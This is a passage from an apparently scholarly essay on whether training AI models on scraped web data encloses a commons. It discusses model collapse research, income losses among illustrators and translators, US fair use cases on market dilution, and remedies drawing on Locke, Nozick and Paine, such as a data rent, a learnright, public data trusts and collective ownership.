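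Korean Wikipedia shows that language models can help replenish the shared web. One of its editors built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles into Korean and to draft new ones with sources, and released it in spring 2025. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, interviewed ten of its users and analysed the edits, which carry a visible tag. In ten months, only 55 editors used it, and they produced 11.1% of all new articles and 27.0% of all text added. The articles were longer than others and drew more readers.

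WikiVault suited people who already knew Wikipedia's rules, and its users spent more of their time reviewing. When articles began to arrive faster than the community could check them, editors organised extra reviews and eventually limited the tool's use. They also noticed that translation brought over English editors' decisions about what deserved an article and how to present it, and some put more effort into Korean subjects that the tool couldn't cover. Song and colleagues credit the outcome partly to the fact that the community chose the tool, could see every edit made with it and could restrict it. One co-author belongs to Wikimedia Korea, which supported WikiVault's development.

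Whether translating an English article into Korean replenishes the common depends on who uses the common. A Korean reader who doesn't know English gains a new article, but a later data collector who already has the original gains very little, because the translation contains the same facts.

### Training on machine-written text

Much of the concern about machine-written pages is that they will make later models worse. When models train on other models' output, rare facts are more likely to be lost than common ones. Suppose that one page in a thousand mentions some rare fact, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes a thousand new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on those pages, it may have no example of the fact to learn from, and no later model trained only on its predecessor's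 pages could then recover it.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. By the ninth round, the output had degraded so much that a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

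But that experiment threw away the human text after the first round, which the web doesn't do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added each round's machine-written text to the original data instead of replacing it, and the models stopped getting steadily worse. In the rare-fact example, the first thousand pages are still there for the third model to read. A web that only adds machine-written pages is closer to this second experiment, although the real web also loses some old pages every year.

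Developers now deliberately train on machine-written text. A language model wrote 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, the dataset that Su and colleagues built from Common Crawl. It did so mostly by rewriting web pages or turning them into questions and answers. DeepSeek's R1 was one of the best open models of its time even though its web data contained many OpenAI answers. The evidence no longer supports the prediction that AI text on the web will ruin the models that train on it, at least while developers keep the human originals and filter what they add.

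Rewriting old pages doesn't produce new information. A model can turn one forum post about a dishwasher into fifty, but none of them will contain the error codes for next spring's machine. In some fields a model can get new information by testing. It can run a program and see whether it crashes, which may be why the loss of Stack Overflow's questions has hurt developers less than many expected. But it can't take the back off a dishwasher or remember what a street looked like in 1974, so later collectors still depend on people to write such things down. A large volume of machine-written pages also makes those people's posts harder to find, especially for newcomers with small budgets.

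### If the developer had never scraped anything

Suppose a company trains a chatbot only on books whose copyright has expired and on text it has paid for. The company sends out no crawlers, so it adds nothing to any library's bandwidth bill. But if the chatbot can explain why a dishwasher is beeping, people will still ask it instead of a repair forum, and the forum will lose visitors and perhaps writers.

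A model trained only on licensed data would probably be worse than one also trained on the forum, so scraping accounts for some of the loss. Hypothetically, if a chatbot trained on scraped pages satisfied eighty of every hundred people with a question and the licensed one satisfied sixty, then sixty of the eighty lost visits would come from people's preference for asking a chatbot and only twenty from scraping. Scraping's share of the loss shrinks as licensed data improves. AI Overviews make the effect of training harder to isolate because they answer from pages Google finds at the moment of the search, so a site left out of every training set could still lose readers to a summary of what it published that morning.

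Readers leave the forum because a model's answers are convenient, and they would leave even if the developer had taken nothing from the common and kept nothing to itself. The developer's exclusive control of its model doesn't draw them away, either. DeepSeek gave V4 to everyone, and a person who runs it at home is as absent from the forum as a person who pays OpenAI. This makes the loss of readers hard to bring under the proviso. On Nozick's reading, the forum's members are like a seller whose customers prefer a new shop.

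Gordon's comparison with a world in which the chatbot never existed is more favourable to people who can't use it. Suppose a man can't afford the chatbot in a town where everyone else uses it. He goes to the forum and finds nothing about his model of dishwasher, because its other owners asked the chatbot instead of posting. Without the chatbot the answer would have been there, so he has lost something even though nobody removed a post. If the developer refuses him the model, it refuses him the replacement for what its success took away. If it had released the weights or let him ask for free, the forum would be just as quiet, but he would have his answer.

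## Who gains, who loses and what compensation would cover

Locke's defence of enclosure relies on gains like the one the man with the dishwasher would get from a free chatbot. Someone who improves land "does not lessen but increase the common stock of mankind" (§37), so people who own no land can still end up with more to eat. Locke had also heard that in Spain a man could sow neglected land he had no title to, and that the locals were grateful for the corn (§36).

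Locke's boldest version of the argument concerns one poor person, the English day labourer. A king in America, he writes, "feeds, lodges, and is clad worse than a day Labourer in England" (§41). The labourer has no land and still lives better than the king, so on Locke's account even the people whom enclosure shuts out are better off. A developer who borrows the argument needs to claim that even the people left out benefit, not just that the total gain is large.

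The size of the gain also depends on what it is measured against. Locke's ten-to-one ratio compares ploughed land with wilderness, but the fields that English landowners enclosed were already feeding villagers. *AI automation is enclosure* (Vipra, 2025) cites an estimate, based on land values between 1500 and 1912, that enclosure raised efficiency by at most 3 or 4 per cent. People were also using the web before anyone trained models on it, so a fair estimate of what models add would exclude the value people already got from its pages.

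### What people get from the models

Much of what developers give back is free to users. The big chatbots have free versions, and anyone with suitable machines can run DeepSeek's V4, so sales figures miss most of the benefit. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure it by finding out how much Americans would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Over twelve months and roughly 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, many times what the leading developers earned from generative AI in the United States that year.

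For the purposes of the proviso, the $98 probably overstates what any one user gains. Someone who gives up a chatbot for a month falls behind colleagues who keep theirs, and may find that the forum they used to rely on has gone quiet. Part of the $98 reflects these disadvantages, which nobody would face if chatbots had never existed. But models are much better than they were in 2024 and more people use them, so the total gain for 2026 could easily be larger.

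In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Across 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most. The best agents gained little, although the assistant had learned what a good reply looks like largely from their conversations. This counts against the hope that gains will return on their own to the people whose work made them possible.

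AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example of a gift to the common stock. DeepMind trained it on structures that scientists had spent decades depositing in a public database. Since 2022 a free database has offered its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Rival companies can use them, as can biologists who never contributed a structure. This case differs from web scraping, though, because the scientists deposited their work for others to build on, and most people who post on the web have not offered theirs to developers.

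### What writers, illustrators and translators lose

Translators have the longest record of competing with machines. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States in *Lost in Translation* (2025). Jobs for translators grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more, and the researchers estimate that by 2023 the country had about 28,000 fewer of these jobs than it would otherwise have had. Most of the period they studied came before chatbots, so the estimate is limited evidence about the effect of recent models, though it shows that the trend began before them.

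In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire by the job. They compared people in occupations whose work ChatGPT could do, such as writing, with people in less exposed ones, before and after ChatGPT's launch. The exposed freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Freelancers with the best records did no better than the rest. These averages cover the first few months after the launch of a model that is weak by current standards, so they are more likely to understate the present effect than to overstate it.

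More recent figures are self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025), by Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain. Of these, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, often by taking the other work that supports their novel writing, and 85% expected it to do so in future. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to it. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer either survey, and freelancers often can't know why a client stopped hiring them.

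Publishers' losses start with readers who don't click through to their sites. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. Google tends to show summaries for questions that a few sentences can answer, so some of the difference would exist without the summaries. The loss was only about 5% in the Wikipedia comparison, which controlled for more factors.

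There is enough evidence to conclude that some people have lost income to generative AI, but not enough to estimate how much of that loss comes from training on scraped pages.

### Five million dollars and one illustrator

Suppose a developer releases an image generator, and each of its 100,000 customers is $40 a year better off after paying for it. The developer makes a profit of $1 million a year. Before counting any losses, the total gain is $5 million a year.

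The illustrator who drew Faustus used to earn $40,000 a year. Some of her clients now use the generator instead, and her income has fallen by $9,000. She also relied on a library's online archive of old engravings, all out of copyright and available nowhere else. The library closed the archive after the developer's crawlers swamped it, and the developer keeps the only other copy to itself. Finding substitutes costs her $3,000 a year. The generator saves her $1,000 a year on rough sketches, so she is $11,000 a year worse off overall.

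Subtracting $11,000 from $5 million leaves a net gain of $4,989,000, which passes a test based on total gains and losses. An economist might add that the customers could make up her whole loss by paying eleven cents each. But the test requires only that they could pay, and because nobody actually does, she gets no help with her rent. The $9,000 hardly affects the total anyway, because her former clients kept that money.

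Nozick's test applies to her individually, so the customers' $4 million can't make up for her loss. Nozick also leaves out losses to competition, which excludes $9,000 of her $11,000 loss. The remaining $2,000 is the $3,000 she loses without free use of the engravings, minus the $1,000 she gains from the generator. The developer owes her that $2,000, or it could put its copy of the archive online instead, which would cost it almost nothing.

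This assumes that the right baseline is a world where the archive stayed open. Milburn uses a lower baseline, a world where nobody owns anything. An illustrator with $31,000 a year is far better off than she would be there, so the developer owes her nothing. Closing the archive could still breach the condition for a very poor person who had relied on it and gained little else from private property.

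She could therefore be owed nothing, $2,000 or $11,000. Most people who sympathise with artists have the last figure in mind, but the proviso doesn't support it. To claim the other $9,000, she needs an argument that losses through competition sometimes count.

### Market dilution

An American judge deciding whether copying is fair use weighs four factors, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the copied work. Lost sales plainly count if people buy the copy instead of the original. Courts are now arguing about whether they also count when people buy something new that the copying made possible.

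In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. They argued that Llama could repeat passages and that Meta had cost them licence fees. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments and ruled for Meta, but he described a third that he found much stronger. A model trained on books can produce large numbers of new ones, and these may crowd out the authors' books even if they don't copy a sentence. He doubted this would hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but thought it might stop the next Agatha Christie from finding readers.

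Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* quotes Chhabria as expecting that "market dilution will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor". The authors suing Meta had hardly tried to prove such dilution. According to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*, he wrote that his own finding of no significant harm "may be in significant tension with reality".

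The US Copyright Office had endorsed the same theory a month earlier, in a draft report on AI training. The office worried about the speed and scale at which models produce work of the same kind as their training data, and conceded that it was in "uncharted territory". President Trump fired the head of the office shortly after the draft appeared, which leaves the draft's standing unclear.

Judge William Alsup took the opposite view in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week as *Kadrey*. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces more competing writers. Both judges held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Bruni explains in *Training on Trial* that they disagreed about pirated books, and Alsup's ruling that Anthropic had infringed copyright by keeping them led to a $1.5 billion settlement.

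Edward Lee, a law professor, attacks the dilution theory in *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny* (2025). Dilution comes from trademark law, where it protects famous brands, and Lee thinks it has no place in copyright. Nobody can own a genre, so a new romance that copies nothing from an older one harms the older book's author only as any rival would. The US Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights to "their respective Writings", and Lee argues that protecting them from other people's original writings exceeds this power. He adds that a rule against too much new expression would violate the First Amendment. Lee also points out on his website about these lawsuits, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), that Chhabria's remarks on dilution were not needed for the decision and so don't bind other courts.

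Copyhype, a blog on copyright law, calls this kind of argument a logical fallacy that misreads fair use. A good reply along those lines is that the theory wouldn't let anyone ban a new romance. The developer has already copied books without permission and is asking the court to excuse the copying as fair use. The court is deciding whether the consequences of that copying are a reason to refuse. A developer that had paid for its training data could flood the market with romances without having to claim fair use.

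But that last point also shows that dilution is an odd remedy for authors. A novelist who loses half her readers to machine-written books has a claim if the developer scraped its data but not if it paid other writers for their work, though her loss is the same. Bruni's related concern is that a generator can have a new purpose and still replace the works it learned from, whereas copiers with a new purpose in earlier fair use cases usually served a different market. Bruni proposes that courts recognise "value-extraction", in which a developer takes what is valuable in authors' expression without sustaining the incentives that produced it. That is closer to the worry about an unreplenished web than to the worry about lost sales.

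Unlike the proviso, dilution treats the illustrator's $9,000 as evidence in a case about her drawing. If the developer had no right to copy the drawing, it may owe her the income she lost as a result, because she holds title to the drawing. Lee and Nozick agree that if the developer never copied anything of hers, she has lost business to a competitor and has no claim to the money.

### Where the cases stand

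No US appeals court has ruled on a generative model. The closest ruling came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' win against Ross Intelligence in the first US appeals court decision on fair use in AI training. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) explains that Ross had used thousands of Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a competing search engine, which found court opinions but didn't generate text. The court called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, which suggests that the ruling may not settle much for chatbots.

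There was no early appeal of the fair use ruling in *Kadrey*, and Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed a trial on other issues as the next step in July. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to treating AI-generated "mash-ups" of lyrics as fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called the company's arguments "slippery".

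The largest test of dilution is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. He is handling the combined lawsuits of *The New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the companies and 8 for neither side, with at least 44 of the 56 discussing dilution. Kang works for the Authors Alliance, which filed one of the briefs against the theory and calls dilution "ordinary competition". Publishers and entertainment unions support the theory. The US government has told the court that it is "deeply flawed" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States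 files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*).

The Wikimedia Foundation, which took neither side, told the court that training the models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). This fetching also lets AI summaries draw readers away from the original pages.

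### Paine's ground rent

Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, thought that enclosure created a debt to everyone, whether or not they had lost a particular field. *Agrarian Justice* (1797) starts from a principle much like Nozick's, that nobody born into a civilised society should be worse off than if they had been born before it existed. Farming had made land far more productive, but it had also produced a new kind of poverty.

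Paine argued that crops and improvements belong to the farmer but the ground itself belongs to humanity, so every owner of cultivated land owes the rest a "ground rent". He would collect it through a 10 per cent tax on inherited property. The money would go into a national fund that paid everyone fifteen pounds at 21 and ten pounds a year from the age of 50. Rich people would receive it too, because it was payment for something they had owned, not charity.

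Vipra applies this to AI, but argues that AI encloses people's capacity to earn a living from their intellect, and that data matters mainly as a convenient thing to tax. Vipra takes the companies' forecasts at face value and asks what would follow if models did most intellectual work for less than people can live on. English villagers who lost their commons could at least work in factories, but Vipra doubts that workers replaced by AI would have a similar alternative, and concludes that they would not even have their labour to sell.

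Calling this earning capacity a common is a strain. The illustrator's skill was always her own, and she still has it after her clients leave. Vipra concedes that earning capacity wasn't a common, or open to enclosure, until AI appeared. A critic could say that Vipra has given competition a new name, and that weavers lost their earning capacity to power looms in the same sense.

In the island example, the ten landowners met Nozick's condition only because Ruth could earn twelve baskets a year from them, two more than she would have picked in the wild. Suppose somebody sells them a harvesting machine, and they now offer her four. The seller has taken no land and has only outcompeted her. But the landowners no longer meet the condition, and to keep their titles they would have to provide her with another six baskets a year. Competition doesn't breach the proviso by itself, but here it has cut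 the wages that made up for what the landowners took.

If AI costs some illustrators part of their income, Nozick's justification for property still holds, because their other wages keep them above his baseline. If AI left most people with nothing to sell, almost every kind of property would lose that justification, and the owners of farms and houses would owe compensation along with the owners of models. Paine's proposed tax on property in general seems to suit that situation better than a tax on training data.

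Vipra prefers a "data rent", a charge on each gigabyte of data used to train a model, which would fund a universal basic income. Data comes from nearly everyone, while a few firms in a few countries control computing power. The tax authority could also measure the data at one clear point, the training run, and companies would have to pay even if they made no profit.

The rate would be hard to set, though. At four bytes a token, V4's training corpus comes to roughly 130,000 gigabytes, so paying one dollar to each of the world's eight billion people would require a charge of about $60,000 per gigabyte on that run. DeepSeek, which releases its weights, would pay as much as a company that kept them secret. Developers would also have a reason to train on less data or reuse it. Vipra leaves the rate to democratic decision and accepts that data would be a poor proxy if models stopped needing so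 much of what people write. A language model produced nearly a third of Nemotron-CC, so a tax authority would already have to decide whether machine-written text counts.

### Whom each remedy reaches

*Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal 2024) explains why paying people for their own data tends to disappoint them. An artist as distinctive as Rutkowski can point to an effect on a particular model, but most people's individual data is "practically worthless" and becomes valuable only in a large collection. People who sell their data through companies that help them do so typically earn between $5 and $15 a month.

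The same arithmetic limits the learnright, the proposed right to license AI training. If a developer shared $10 million a year equally among the 600 million pictures it trained on, an illustrator with fifty pictures in the collection would get 83 cents a year. Even Thomas Kinkade, the most frequent artist in the sample behind Castro's figures, would get less than $8,000. The settlement in *Bartz* works out at about $3,000 a book, but the defendant paid that to avoid a trial over piracy, where the law allows large damages for each work, so the figure doesn't measure what each book added to a model.

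*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* expects bargaining to produce a fair degree of revenue sharing, which it probably would for a newspaper with millions of articles. The essay begins with artists, publishers and the millions of workers AI may displace, but a learnright pays only copyright holders. The support agents from whom the assistant learned its best replies would get nothing, because their employer owned their words. Vipra adds that developers could pay every copyright holder and still automate everyone else's work.

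Others would replace the author's permission with a levy or a compulsory licence, under which a developer may train on anything if it pays a set fee. This would compensate more authors than separate negotiations could, since no author would have to find a buyer. It would also remove authors' power to refuse, which matters more to some illustrators than the money.

Furendal thinks training data is better treated as a common that everyone owns, because models learn from almost all of digitised culture, including the work of people long dead, and no list of living authors could cover all the contributors. The companies would then owe compensation to everybody, as landowners did in Paine's argument. Furendal considers the objection that data is like a stream, and that a company which builds a power plant on it owns the electricity and leaves the water running for the next plant. He replies that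 the data will never again be so easy to use, because developers reached it when it was full of human writing and before generative AI had disrupted the sites that produce it. Part of this reply relies on the fear that training on machine-written text ruins models, and later experiments have weakened the case for that fear. The evidence of closed sites supports the rest, but only for material that was common in the first place.

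A public data trust, a body that holds data for the public and sets the terms for its use, would act on the common more directly. It could keep copies of public-domain pages from sites that close, so that later collectors and historians could still access them. In the invented case, this would restore the illustrator's access to her engravings. Without the $3,000 cost, she would be $1,000 ahead, not counting what she lost to competition, and Nozick's condition would be met without any payment to her.

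Open weights help people whom a developer would otherwise shut out of the model, such as the man with the dishwasher. They do little for the illustrator. She could run the generator for free, but so could her former clients and new competitors, and her commissions might fall further.

| Remedy | Whom it reaches | What it repairs | The illustrator in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnright | Copyright holders | Lack of a say over training, with some payment | 83 cents a year and the power to refuse |
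| Levy or compulsory licence | Authors whose work developers use | Lack of payment | A similar sum without the power to refuse |
| Data rent | Everyone | Lost earnings, if the rate is high enough | The same payment as anyone else |
| Public data trust | Anyone who wants to use the material | Lost access to the common | Her engravings back |
| Open weights | Anyone who can run the model or use a service built on it | Exclusion from the model | A free generator and more competition |
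| Collective ownership | Citizens or workers who hold shares | Lack of control, and part of the lost income | A dividend and a vote |

Collective ownership could mean that a government funds its own research laboratory, buys shares in AI companies, or requires companies to hand over some of their profits as shares in a citizens' fund that pays everyone a dividend. Furendal thinks people would find a dividend easier to accept than a tax, because they would receive it as part-owners rather than as dependants of the people who built the models.

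Yet Furendal concedes that the argument from a digital common shows only that companies owe fair compensation, which a basic income or a capital grant might provide without any change of ownership. He thinks the better reason for collective ownership is political. A handful of very rich companies can make some laws too damaging for a government to pass, possibly including the tax meant to fund the compensation. Layman had a similar worry about Ruth's dependence on the ten landowners.
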